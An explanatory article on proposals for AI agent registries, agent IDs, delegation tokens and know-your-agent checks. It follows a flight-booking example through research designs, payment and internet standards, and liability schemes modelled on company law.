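# Agent registries and know-your-agent checks: proposals to register AI agents and verify who runs them

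## What it means to register an agent and to check one

An agent registry is a list of AI agents, or of the people and firms that run them, that others can consult. A government, an industry body or a company may keep it. In a know-your-agent (KYA) check, a website, bank or shop verifies who runs an agent, whom the agent acts for and what it may do before dealing with it. Researchers were proposing identifiers for agents by January 2024, and companies began to sell checks in 2025. Governments started instead with registers of algorithms and AI systems, some of which are older than the current wave of agents.

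### The parties to a booking

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying, sending or changing records, with some independence from the person it acts for. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, which increases as a system acts more directly in the world, pursues more distant goals and needs less human instruction on how to reach them. An image classifier has very little agency, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday has a good deal more. Any law that requires agents to register therefore needs a registration threshold, a test for which agents or operators must register.

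Suppose a traveller asks an assistant on her phone to buy a seat to Lisbon on Friday for less than €200. She is the user, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. The airline's booking site is the service, which means any website, bank, shop, platform or public authority that an agent deals with. The travel company that runs the assistant and offers it to the public is the operator. The developer is the organisation that built the model or the agent software. This example has two developers, a laboratory that trained the model and a software firm that wrote the program connecting it to a browser and to the traveller's card. Some laws use "provider" or "deployer" for one or other of these parties, and Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for the operator.

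The traveller's instruction is a delegation, meaning that a user gives an agent limited authority and can revoke it. Here the authority covers one route, one day and one price.

One party often fills several roles. If the traveller downloads free agent software and runs it on her own laptop, she is both user and operator, and no travel company has her name on file. Some agents seem to have no user at all. RNWY's *Know Your Agent (KYA)* (2026), a post by a company that builds identity systems for autonomous agents, gives the example of Truth Terminal, which gathered more than $1 million in cryptocurrency with very little human oversight. RNWY concludes that such agents should be able to register without a human behind them. That seems premature, because somebody set the software up and somebody keeps it running, and that person is its operator, even if nobody gives it daily instructions.

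### Requests without a name

What the airline sees depends on how the assistant connects. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, points out that some agents sign their traffic, while others click through the customer's own browser or app, where the airline may be unable to tell them from the customer. If the assistant connects from a data centre instead, the airline sees a program that runs around the clock and keeps retrying until it succeeds. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* observes that fraud systems are designed to treat this behaviour as suspicious. An airline that turns the assistant away loses a sale, but one that lets such programs in will sooner or later admit a thief with a stolen card.

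The same problem arises between businesses. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* describes a supplier that receives a purchase order from another firm's procurement agent and cannot tell whether the agent is genuine, is acting within its limits or is impersonating a real buyer.

After something goes wrong, the problem is tracing the agent responsible. If the assistant buys forty seats instead of one, or someone uses a similar agent to empty a stranger's loyalty account, the airline has a log with a network address and perhaps an access key. The key may not identify a particular agent, because many organisations do not give their agents separate identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of only 21.9% that do. Another 45.6% run agents on shared keys, and the rest let them use credentials meant for people. An investigator who follows a shared key can at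 best identify a company, and then has to ask which of its programs was responsible, which the company may not know.

### Identifier, registry and check

Debate about these problems often treats agent IDs, registries and checks as one thing. An agent ID is an identifier attached to an agent, which others can use to look up information about it. The assistant might send one with its booking request. From the ID alone, the airline can learn only whether it has seen the same string of characters before. A registry connects that string to facts, such as the name of the travel company. The airline does the check itself by reading the ID, looking up the entry, confirming that the sender is entitled to use that ID, and deciding whether to sell. In a rough parallel with cars, the number plate is the ID, the vehicle register is the registry, and a police officer who looks up a plate at the roadside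 does the check. Anyone who skips the check can be fooled by a copied plate.

Any of the three can exist without the others. Kaliya Young, a specialist in decentralised identity quoted in Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026), favours identifiers that anybody can create without a central registry, because each comes with its own cryptographic key. A government can also keep a registry that no airline checks. *AgentFacts* (2025), a proposed standard for describing agents, rejects central registries as bottlenecks and single points of failure, and rejects self-description because nobody has verified it. It proposes instead that several authorities each vouch for the part of an agent's record that they are competent to judge.

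*Verifiable identity for AI agents*, a draft specification from Agent Name Service, illustrates registration and checking with a payments agent. The agent's name is bound to a web domain, the page lists its registration as current, and the agent has proved that it holds the matching key. Without that proof, an impostor could copy the name.

Loosemore's version of the check covers more than identity. The service verifies the operator's digital signature, checks that the user's permission covers this action and is still in force, and then applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a new confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible. Those limits need no registry, and they are the most robust part of the scheme because they also work on agents that never declare themselves.

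An agent can pass a check and still perform unreliably. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates who is acting, and with what authority, from how reliably the agent performs, and proposes a separate document for reliability. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so a credential that proves what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Even if the airline correctly establishes that a real company runs the assistant and that the traveller set a limit of €200, the assistant may still book a flight for the wrong Friday.

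### Where "know your agent" comes from

The phrase "know your agent" (KYA) adapts "know your customer" (KYC), the name for laws that make banks and some other firms verify who their customers are. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, credits the phrase to a 2025 paper by Tomer Jordi Chaffer, which RNWY dates to February. A personal blog, mhrsntrk's *Know Your Agent (KYA)* (2025), used it in the same sense on 6 February 2025, and it is unclear which came first. The identity company Trulioo writes that it and the payments firm PayOS "first introduced" the term, but their white paper dates from August 2025, and Skyfire, another payments company, was already advertising Know-Your-Agent in a press release that June. KYA takes the identification step from banking. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, cites the American rule that a bank's procedures must let it form a reasonable belief that it knows each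 customer's true identity. A KYA check applies the same test to the party behind an agent, and also checks whether the agent has authority to act for that party. Birch and Hoffart (2025), in *Know your agent*, consider this much more complicated than the checks that firms already make on customers, businesses and employees. Unlike KYC, KYA is mostly not a legal duty. PYMNTS reports that a note from the International Monetary Fund calls on regulators to create one, with verifiable identities for financial bots linked to legal entities.

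### What one entry stands for

An entry in an agent registry can stand for at least four things, so "register the agent" is ambiguous. The choice among them, called the unit of registration, determines what people can learn from the registry.

| Unit of registration | The entry in the flight example | What a third party learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The travel company | Which legal person to contact, block or sue | Which of the company's agents made the booking, and for whom |
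| Agent product | The current version of the company's booking assistant | Which model and tools the assistant uses, and what it is for | Who is using it at the moment |
| Running instance | The one copy of the assistant that is buying this ticket | Which actions came from the same copy | Whether anyone authorised the purchase |
| User-agent link | The traveller's permission: Lisbon, Friday, under €200 | Whom the agent acts for and what it may do | How the assistant works and how often it errs |

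Operators are the easiest to register because companies already have names, addresses and registration numbers, and they change slowly. Products are harder because they change often. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that agents update, change tools and switch model providers, and infers that a single check is not enough. *AgentFacts* gives the information in a record an expiry date for the same reason. Registering the underlying model would not solve this problem. Two assistants built on one model share what Otsuka and colleagues call a model-level identity, however differently they behave, so an airline that learned only the model's name would know very little about the program on its site.

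Registering running instances is difficult because the same assistant may run as thousands of copies at once, each of which may last only minutes. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, a category wider than AI agents, which found 144 of them for every human identity. No office could process applications on that scale, so software would have to register instances automatically by issuing a short-lived certificate to each copy as it starts. Even then, it is unclear what to count. The assistant might start a second agent to compare fares, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

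Researchers agree most on the link between an agent and its user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that recent work has converged on delegated authority as the central element of agent identity, and it cites the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, for the view that agents should stop acting as if they were the user. If the assistant logs in with the traveller's password, neither the airline nor a court can tell her decisions from the software's. A separate credential that reads "this assistant, for this customer, up to €200" preserves the difference. If the assistant hands part of the job to a sub-agent, and that sub-agent delegates further, each one should get no more authority than the agent that delegated to it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegation with several steps.

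A public list of these links would also record people's purchases and errands. That is a strong reason to put each link in a credential that the agent carries and only the service reads, and to limit public registries to operators and products.

### What registration is for

Advocates claim three purposes for registration, one of which is tracing harm. Chan and colleagues argue that when malicious users cause damage with agents, enforcers will need some way to identify those users and hold them accountable. For the forty unwanted seats, the useful record is one that leads from the running copy to the operator, and from there to the user. Such tracing should work well for accidents and careless operators. Fraudsters, however, have good reason to stay off the registry or register under a false name, so registration affects them only if services refuse unregistered agents or somebody verifies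 the entries.

Registration can also inform counterparties before they commit. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* breaks KYA into five checks, including which legal person stands behind the agent, what the agent can do, what it is allowed to do, and who can pause it or put things right afterwards. The paper distinguishes ability from permission, since the assistant may be able to buy a business-class seat that the traveller never allowed. An airline that has to answer within a second or so will care about the operator and the permission, and will rarely read a technical file on the product.

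Governments, by contrast, want to know which agents are deployed. Some harms cannot be seen in any single transaction. Chan and colleagues give the example of hiring agents, whose bias might show only when someone compares their use across many companies. They also warn that agents built on the same model could fail in the same way at the same time. Current measurements are poor. RNWY reports a Visa figure of a 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to American retail sites over a year, while PYMNTS gives 805% for the year to Black Friday 2025. The periods and methods may differ, but a regulator could not plan much from either number. To track deployment, a list of products and their operators would be enough, and entries for individual copies would add little useful information.

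Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption, because such measures carry privacy risks and could concentrate power in the companies that hold the information.

Existing schemes and proposals register different things for different purposes. Researchers have designed agent IDs, and legal scholars have adapted mechanisms from company law. The European Union has legislated for a database of high-risk AI systems, and public bodies in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States publish registers of the algorithms they use. In China, companies submit details of an algorithm or AI service to the internet regulator through a filing procedure (*bei'an*), and in 2026 the country added a policy on agents. The AI AGENT Act in the United States and Estonia's agent code are initiatives specifically about agents, and some companies sell KYA checks to merchants and banks. These eight cases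 differ in who must register, what the record contains, what a service must check, and who pays when an agent does harm. They also differ in whether they work across borders, which would probably require mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's registration or certificate as equal to its own.

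## Agent IDs in the research literature

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed the idea of agent IDs with varying co-authors in three papers between January 2024 and January 2025. The first, *Visibility into AI Agents*, covered identifiers fairly briefly, alongside monitoring agents as they run and keeping logs that investigators could consult later.

The simplest identifier would reveal only that an agent took part in a transaction. A fuller version would point to one particular agent and to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The card could describe the underlying model and its test results, that agent's tools and goals, and the people and firms behind it. If victims reported a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier in the transaction records to the card and ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down. The principle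 was that riskier activities justify fuller records, but how much a card should contain remained open. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, urged governments to support identifiers that show which developer is accountable for an agent.

### An ID for each session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) turned the sketch into a design. It proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, meaning one user and one history of interaction, or roughly a single chat session. Information about the product alone could mislead a service, because two sessions with the same assistant can behave quite differently if their users gave different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. Similarly, the tail number of a Boeing 747 leads to that particular aircraft's maintenance record.

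The ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. Attributes are any information that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance. The paper tentatively suggests that operators start with a system card (a document describing a system and its tests), a database of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. Auditor certificates could come later. Including the user's identity might be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an agent to critical infrastructure.

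Issuing an ID would be mostly automatic. When the traveller from the flight example opens a new session with her booking assistant, the travel company's software generates a new identifier. If she returns to a saved session, it keeps its ID, because its earlier instructions and mistakes still affect what it does. If she asks for a second answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original. If the company changes the underlying model, the system code changes too. Whenever the assistant contacts the airline, its software includes the ID in the request as a short piece of text.

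None of this needs a public registry, since the operator can keep the records itself, and a public list of every session would be very long. But an operator cannot detect every new instance. The traveller could paste an old conversation into a new session, which would break the link between the two. She could also combine assistants from two operators in one program, and neither operator would see the combination. Operators could look for similarities between a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues would reserve such intrusive methods for high-stakes uses.

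The airline, the traveller and any other agent in the exchange would receive the ID directly, while auditors and regulators would get it from records. Different readers could see different attributes. For example, a government authority might be entitled to the traveller's name when the airline is not. This protection is easily broken, because anyone who has the name can pass it on.

An airline that receives an ID must check that nobody altered it in transit, that the travel company issued it, and that it belongs to the assistant making the request. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes using existing tools. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, digital signatures prove who issued the ID, and techniques for tracing the origin of images could tie the ID to a particular output. The paper sets aside whether the airline should trust the travel company and whether the ID's attributes are accurate,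 which are probably harder problems than forgery. By April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so a genuine ID could have pointed to an outdated description.

A service can already revoke an agent's access key or block its network address, but neither stops the agent from using other services. If a faulty agent with an ID were spamming several forums, they could all report it to the operator, who would see that the complaints concerned one session and could stop it. IDs would help less in criminal cases. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that creates sub-agents to make scam calls, and concede that police could try to trace the calls through internet providers, so IDs might only save time.

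### Would services demand IDs without a law?

An operator gains little by issuing IDs that nobody asks for. Chan and colleagues expect demand to come partly from the parties that agents deal with. Services want to limit abuse, and a company that deals with another firm's agent wants some assurance that nobody has hijacked it. Both can act without new legislation. A service could offer agents a dedicated software interface that works better than its web pages, and admit only agents with an ID. It could also limit requests from automated visitors without one. Large corporations could avoid unidentified agents, and people's own assistants could reject them, much as browsers warn about insecure websites.

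The precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. It became normal without central enforcement because browser makers, search engines and campaigners pushed for it. *IDs for AI Systems* also suggests that governments could require banks to obtain IDs for large transactions by agents. The paper would focus both legal and commercial pressure where agents have a large effect on the world, such as by making large payments or contacting real people through telephone services, messaging platforms and crowdwork sites. Even there, it recommends only limited experiments in which agents without IDs face restrictions but can still use the service.

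The comparison with HTTPS is weak because a few browser makers could put pressure on every website at once by showing warnings, with little downside for themselves. With agents on the open web, each shop or airline decides which ones to admit, and one that turns away unidentified agents may lose the sale to a competitor. Payments are more promising because a few card networks and payment firms handle a large share of purchases and have their own reasons to reduce fraud.

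A service can demand an ID only from an agent that it recognises as an agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that a service that also deals with ordinary software cannot easily require IDs from every non-human visitor, because ordinary programs have none. Tests that separate people from machines could help identify agents, but only while agents behave differently from people. Offering a better interface to agents with IDs is an incentive only while agents struggle with pages designed for humans, and they warned that this period might be short. Limits on unidentified agents also don't affect an agent that works through a customer's own browser and is mistaken for the customer.

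Demand for IDs also depends on who suffers the harm. A bank that lets a rogue agent empty an account may have to refund the customer, so it has a reason to ask for IDs. A telephone company may lose nothing when an agent uses its lines to deceive a pensioner, and may even earn money from the calls. The pensioner has no say over which agents the company connects. IDs therefore seem particularly useful when agents contact real people, but demand from counterparties is likely to be weak. A legal duty to ask for IDs is probably necessary there, though much less so in payments.

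Agent IDs may be unreliable even if demand for them is strong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it advertised. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, which suggests that the certificate appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. Operators of untrustworthy agents would have the same reason to buy a certificate. Chan and colleagues suggest outside oversight of certifiers and transparency about their methods, but market demand alone might not produce either.

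IDs are also useful only if other parties recognise them, so the first firms to adopt them gain little. By contrast, a tool that reverses an agent's mistakes is useful to its first adopter. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that organisations with few resources might reasonably start with such tools.

### What the scheme would miss and what it could damage

*IDs for AI Systems* covers agents that an operator runs for its users. People who run agents on their own hardware would need another source of IDs, or services that require IDs could lock them out. The paper suggests Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues HTTPS certificates to websites, as a model. This would give people access without making them accountable, since an automatic issuer can confirm that somebody controls a cryptographic key without learning who that person is. *Visibility into AI Agents* had proposed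 that companies renting out computing power watch for large deployments, but this would miss a single fraudster running an agent on a laptop.

Users can also lend an ID or pass on what they bought with it, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors. A stolen or forged ID could lead to accusations against an innocent user who lacks the expertise to show where the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

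The privacy problems are at least as serious. An operator's database may connect an identifier to the user's account, and a thief could steal it or a government could demand it. An assistant that keeps one ID for years would leave a trail across services, much like a browser cookie. Advertisers and political campaigns could use the trail to influence the assistant and, through it, the user. The 2025 paper adds that attackers could use leaked activity records to pick out valuable targets and learn which services they visit. Services might also rank users by information attached to their IDs and wrongly turn some away.

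These drawbacks become harder to avoid as adoption spreads. Chan and colleagues expect that if agents with IDs come to deal mainly with one another, agents without them could be at a severe disadvantage, and users may then have no real choice but to use agents with IDs, even if the system is voluntary for services and operators.

### Recording the user's permission

By January 2025 Chan's group had divided the original proposal into separate functions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* distinguishes identity binding, which connects an agent or its actions to a legal person, from certification, which backs up claims about how the agent works. An agent's ID can present both. Binding need not make anyone's name public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it under defined conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Proposals modelled on company law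 also aim to identify a legal person behind the agent. The 2025 paper leaves open whether there should be a registry of certain agent IDs.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which Chan co-wrote, put the user's grant of authority at the centre. They extend OpenID Connect, the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from a provider such as Google. The process has several steps:

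1. The traveller logs in to the provider, which confirms who she is.
2. She registers her assistant with the provider, or the assistant's software does so in the background.
3. She signs a delegation token, a digital document that refers to her identity record and to the assistant's, and sets out what the assistant may do and for how long.
4. The assistant presents the token to the airline, which checks the signature and the two records before it grants access.

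The provider's records amount to a private registry of agents and their users.

In the case of the forty unwanted seats, an ID lets the airline find out afterwards which session placed the order and which company ran it, while a delegation token for one seat under €200 lets the airline refuse the order. The token is less useful if an attacker hijacks the assistant and books the wrong flight for €190, because the purchase stays within the limits. Only information about the instance itself, such as a recent check for tampering, might then give the airline reason for doubt. The two approaches therefore complement each other, and the agent's record in South's scheme can hold the kind of information that *IDs for AI Systems* describes.

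Writing down an agent's limits is difficult because people give instructions in ordinary language and computers enforce precise rules. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's instruction into formal rules, which the user then reviews. For example, the model would turn an instruction to use one project's folders but not the financial ones into a list of permitted and forbidden folders. The researchers prefer rules about resources, such as folders, accounts and websites, to rules about tasks, because ordinary software can enforce resource rules even when someone has tricked the agent. The review is the weak point, because users who receive frequent approval requests tend to grant them without reading. An attacker might also manipulate the model into writing rules that are too generous.

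*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, describes delegation records as support for decisions that services themselves have to enforce. An airline that accepts the token but ignores the €200 limit gives the traveller no protection. South's team also acknowledges a privacy risk, because the login provider could track an agent from one service to the next. The user or agent could instead hold a signed credential and show it directly to the service, but the supporting software is less mature.

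The token also has a legal purpose. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by a deal that her representative reasonably appeared to have permission to make. A service that can check the actual permission has less need to rely on appearances, although South and colleagues are unsure how courts will adapt the doctrine to AI agents.

### What others have built or proposed since

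Agent identification has advanced fastest in payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes its own protocol and lists several that companies have introduced. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, similar to South's delegation token. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents, and Visa has one for authenticating agents to merchants. This fits the expectation that counterparties would ask for identification first in transactions involving money.

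Standards for other uses are less advanced. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to apply existing login and authorisation standards to agents. Its authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, though it is not yet a standard. A separate proposal, under discussion in the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, includes something like the agent card of 2024. A bot or agent would use the card to publish its identity, purpose, expected traffic and cryptographic keys. The proposal includes an official registry, which would list the fields a card may contain rather than the agents themselves.

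These projects concentrate on signatures and permissions. The incident histories and links between parent and child agents that *IDs for AI Systems* recommended seem to have attracted less engineering work. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no single standard covered the whole life of an agent's identity, and that commercial products issued credentials in incompatible formats. As a result, an ID that one service accepts may not work at another.

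*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an internet draft, is the most direct proposal for a registry. Its October 2026 version borrows its structure from domain names. A governance authority would set policy, a single operator would keep the global database, and competing registrars would enrol agents. The authority does not exist yet, so the draft provides for an interim operator. Each entry would hold a permanent identifier, the enrolment date, whether the agent is still active, its current registrar if it has one, and the keys or hardware that prove control of the identity. At the two strongest levels, each identity requires its own physical chip or security token, which makes false identities expensive to create in bulk. Agents with only software keys can register at the lowest level. The entry must not contain the operator's contact details, the agent's capabilities or its certifications.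 Registrars may collect contact details separately, but the draft does not require a human operator at all, so an airline could confirm that it was dealing with the same agent as last week without knowing whom to hold responsible. Another draft submitted to the IETF starts from a responsible human and traces the agent's authority back to that person. Both are individual drafts, not standards. Drake's April version aimed for the standards track, but the October version seeks only experimental status, and Drake runs all the implementations it lists.

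## Registration modelled on company law

An entry in a registry like Drake's would not identify anyone the airline could sue. To address this, several legal scholars propose registries modelled on the company register, which lets a stranger find the party legally responsible for a business without knowing anyone inside it. Some would also attach legal privileges to registration, such as a limit on the operator's losses or the right to hold property.

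### Why a user cannot simply control an agent

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyses AI agents using the economics and law of delegation, in which the person who delegates is called the principal. In the flight example, the traveller is the principal, and she faces problems familiar to employers. She cannot see how thoroughly the assistant compared fares. Her instructions leave gaps, such as whether a flight with two changes is acceptable. The assistant may favour an airline that pays the travel company a commission, and it may pass part of the job to another agent she did not choose.

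Principals manage human agents by paying for good results, supervising the work and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods transfer well to software. A bonus motivates only an agent that wants money, and it cannot fix the many AI failures that come from incompetence. Close supervision defeats the purpose of delegating, and a second AI system that watches the first can fail in the same ways. Fines and prison do not deter a program that by default values neither money nor freedom. If developers built an agent to care about its own money, they would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

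Kolt would assign liability among the people and firms behind an agent according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Kolt supports agent identifiers and activity logs partly because they help to identify those parties. Ordinary agency law would be a poor basis for assigning this liability, since a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could then escape liability by failing to control their programs.

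*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises work of this kind for relying on the common law, the judge-made tradition of England and the United States, and leaving out civil law and other systems. The criticism is fair for the doctrine of agency but matters less for company registers, which civil-law countries also keep.

### What a company register does

A business that registers in an American state must name a representative and an address for receiving legal papers. Anyone with a claim can look up the entry and sue without tracing the shareholders (Hadfield 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). In exchange for owners putting their company on the public record, company law normally limits their losses to what they invested.

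Hadfield expects that agents able to work on their own for days will need the same kind of public, durable record. Lawmakers must first decide who is liable, because that determines what the record should contain. If they hold users or developers strictly liable (liable even without fault), each entry must lead to an accountable person or business. If they let agents sue and be sued in their own names, the entry must also list the agent's own assets and obligations.

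A legislature could enforce registration by requiring everyone who deals with an agent to check its entry, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. Revoking the entry would then act as an off-switch, because nobody could lawfully trade with the agent.

A proposal in the newsletter AI Frontiers would not require a new law. Agents would place a profile in a third-party registry, counterparties could look up as much of it as the risk justified, and a neutral third party would hold sensitive details in escrow until legal process required their release. This might work well between the airline and the travel company. Hadfield objects that private registries can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction. The pensioner deceived by an agent over the telephone has joined no registry, and the escrowed records would help her only if the agent's operator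 had chosen to register.

### Werbach's three tiers

In *Agents, Inc* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes a three-level registration scheme that would attract operators with legal advantages instead of relying on a duty to register.

Basic registration assigns the agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. The operator gives little and gains little.

Standard registration creates what Werbach calls a "legal-governance object". He treats registration as a constitutive act, meaning that the entry brings the object into existence, just as registering a company creates the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the object's defined attributes as including the agent's function, data access and class of autonomy, and the responsible deployer. In return, the operator receives legal protections, of which limited liability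 is the main attraction. If an operator abuses it, a court can "pierce the veil", which in company law means ignoring the limit and making the people behind the company pay.

Full registration adds two obligations. The operator must post a surety bond, a guarantee that pays claimants up to a fixed sum. It must do this through a smart contract, a blockchain program that can pay out when set conditions are met. The operator must also adopt a Ricardian contract, an agreement that both people and software can read, to govern disputes. An airline dealing with a fully registered assistant would therefore know that some money was available and how to claim it.

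Werbach would also keep the registry on a blockchain, which would make entries hard to alter but would not ensure that operators told the truth when making them.

Werbach expects the scheme to sustain itself without government mandates, because registration would give insurers the information they need to price the risks of agents, and the availability of insurance would make registration more attractive. This seems plausible for established operators with something to lose, but less so for fraudsters, who have no use for limited liability because they plan to disappear before anybody sues. The scheme also needs legislation to limit liability, since a private registry cannot cap what a court awards to an injured third party.

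### Tying the agent to a person and a set of documents

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a proposal that Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, would make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. An operator would enter its agent in an independent registry as a legal object, and the entry would tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Each entry would also be linked cryptographically to "smart legal instruments", legal documents with clauses that software can evaluate. These would set out what the agent may do and could refer to applicable legislation.

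Before the agent acts, a component called the legal interlock checks the proposed act against the documents. It can allow the act, refuse it or escalate it to a named person, and it records the decision. Like South's delegation token, this would stop an order for forty seats, but AULA also covers the operator's own mandate, so an investigator could see which company officer had authorised the assistant to sell flights.

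Blycha and colleagues use military systems to illustrate how AULA handles sub-agents and changes in the model. A controlling agent that creates a sub-agent issues it a credential with narrower authority, and the registry records the sub-agent as a child entry, so its acts remain traceable after it ceases to exist. The entry also records the state of the system, which the software reverifies at intervals. An unauthorised change from learning in the field can trigger revocation.

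Besides giving operators legal certainty, registration would help them record AI systems as assets. Blycha and colleagues point out that companies usually record spending on these systems as an expense because they lack the evidence that accounting rules require for an asset. Registration would create part of that evidence as the company builds the system.

The hardest part is the legal content of the documents. A price limit is easy to compute, but much legislation depends on words such as "reasonable", on which judges disagree. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among AULA's limits, and leave empirical validation open. So far AULA is a detailed design with little evidence that it would work across thousands of organisations.

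### Where the comparison with companies fails

A company has one name and one set of assets, while an agent may run as thousands of short-lived copies. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, adds that the copies can diverge and that one task may involve dozens of them. This weakens Hadfield's off-switch. If all copies share an entry, revoking it because one copy was hijacked also stops thousands of harmless ones. If each copy has its own entry, the operator can replace a revoked copy with an identical one. Revocation would probably have to apply to the operator to have much effect.

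Arbel and colleagues avoid having to count agents by registering companies instead. Humans would own each "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, and AI agents would run it. The government would issue each A-corp a digital key, which agents would use to prove that they belong to the company and to spend its money. Founders would disclose the people who ultimately own the company, known as its beneficial owners, and publicly record any change of ownership. Registration would be compulsory in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare. An airline that took a booking from an A-corp would not learn how many agents had worked on it, but it would know which company's assets backed the booking.

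An agent usually has no assets of its own, so a judgment against it would be worthless. Hadfield accepts that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance as well as registration. Werbach's bond meets this need, but only at the highest tier.

An agent can also change faster than a company. A company replaces its directors through formal decisions, many of which it must report, while the travel company could switch its assistant to a different model overnight and leave the old description on the register. AULA's repeated verification would detect an undeclared switch, but not a change in behaviour caused by new instructions, unless the recorded state included the assistant's instructions.

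Shruti Rajagopalan identifies a more basic difference in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Roman associations, Hindu idols, rivers and modern corporations have all had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without such a person. On this view, a registry that lists agents without naming a responsible human omits what made the company register work.

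### A step towards personhood?

Registration alone does not have to make an AI agent a legal person. Hadfield notes that American law already requires the registration of cars, medical devices and pesticides, none of which is a legal person. AULA registers agents as objects and ties them to people and firms, who keep the rights and duties. Werbach's "legal-governance object" comes closer to personhood, because registration at that level changes the operator's legal position as well as the information available about the agent.

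The A-corp is designed to have legal personhood while AI agents make its decisions. The closest legislative attempt is in Argentina, whose government sent Congress a bill for "automated companies" on 29 May 2026. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Analysts quoted in Culshaw (2026), *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un "campo de experimentación"*, called the plan a leap into the void. The bill was still before Congress in late September.

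Argentina's bill on AI-run companies is less radical than its critics suggest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that it requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Arbel and colleagues object instead that, although the company must answer for its agents' harms and carry "Automatizada" in its name, the bill provides no registry or keys with which a victim could work out whose agent caused the damage. A human representative does not solve that problem, because the victim first has to know which company to approach.

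They reply to Harari that agents are entering these systems anyway, and that the only question is whether agents enter anonymously or under names and with assets that the law can reach. This omits a third option, which is to register the agent under a responsible person's name and give it no standing of its own.

However, they have another argument for personhood. When a Walmart employee goes rogue, the law pursues the employee, who could have prevented the harm, and not necessarily the shareholders. Any agent needs computing power, whatever its goal, so a court that can seize an A-corp's assets has some leverage over the agent itself. This conflicts with Kolt's doubts about punishing software. The argument may hold for an agent that pursues a goal for months and plans around the risk of losing its resources. But the threat would not deter an assistant that books the wrong Friday because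 it misread a date, so the operator, who could have tested it better, remains the party worth deterring. An agent with resources to protect would also have an interest of its own, which Kolt considers dangerous.

### A shield for operators?

The worry about limited liability is more serious, because some of these schemes openly offer it as an advantage. Suppose the travel company's assistant orders forty seats at €190 instead of one, and the airline has to refund the other thirty-nine after it is too late to resell them. The airline has lost €7,410. It can claim the whole sum if the travel company is fully liable, but if registration limits the claim to a €5,000 bond, the airline bears the remaining €2,410, although it had no control over the assistant.

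Limited liability is reasonable for shareholders because most of them do not run the business. But an agent's operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides when to release an update. By Kolt's test, the operator is often the party best able to prevent the harm, so limiting its losses protects the wrong party. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A statutory limit on liability could give operators part of the protection Air Canada sought.

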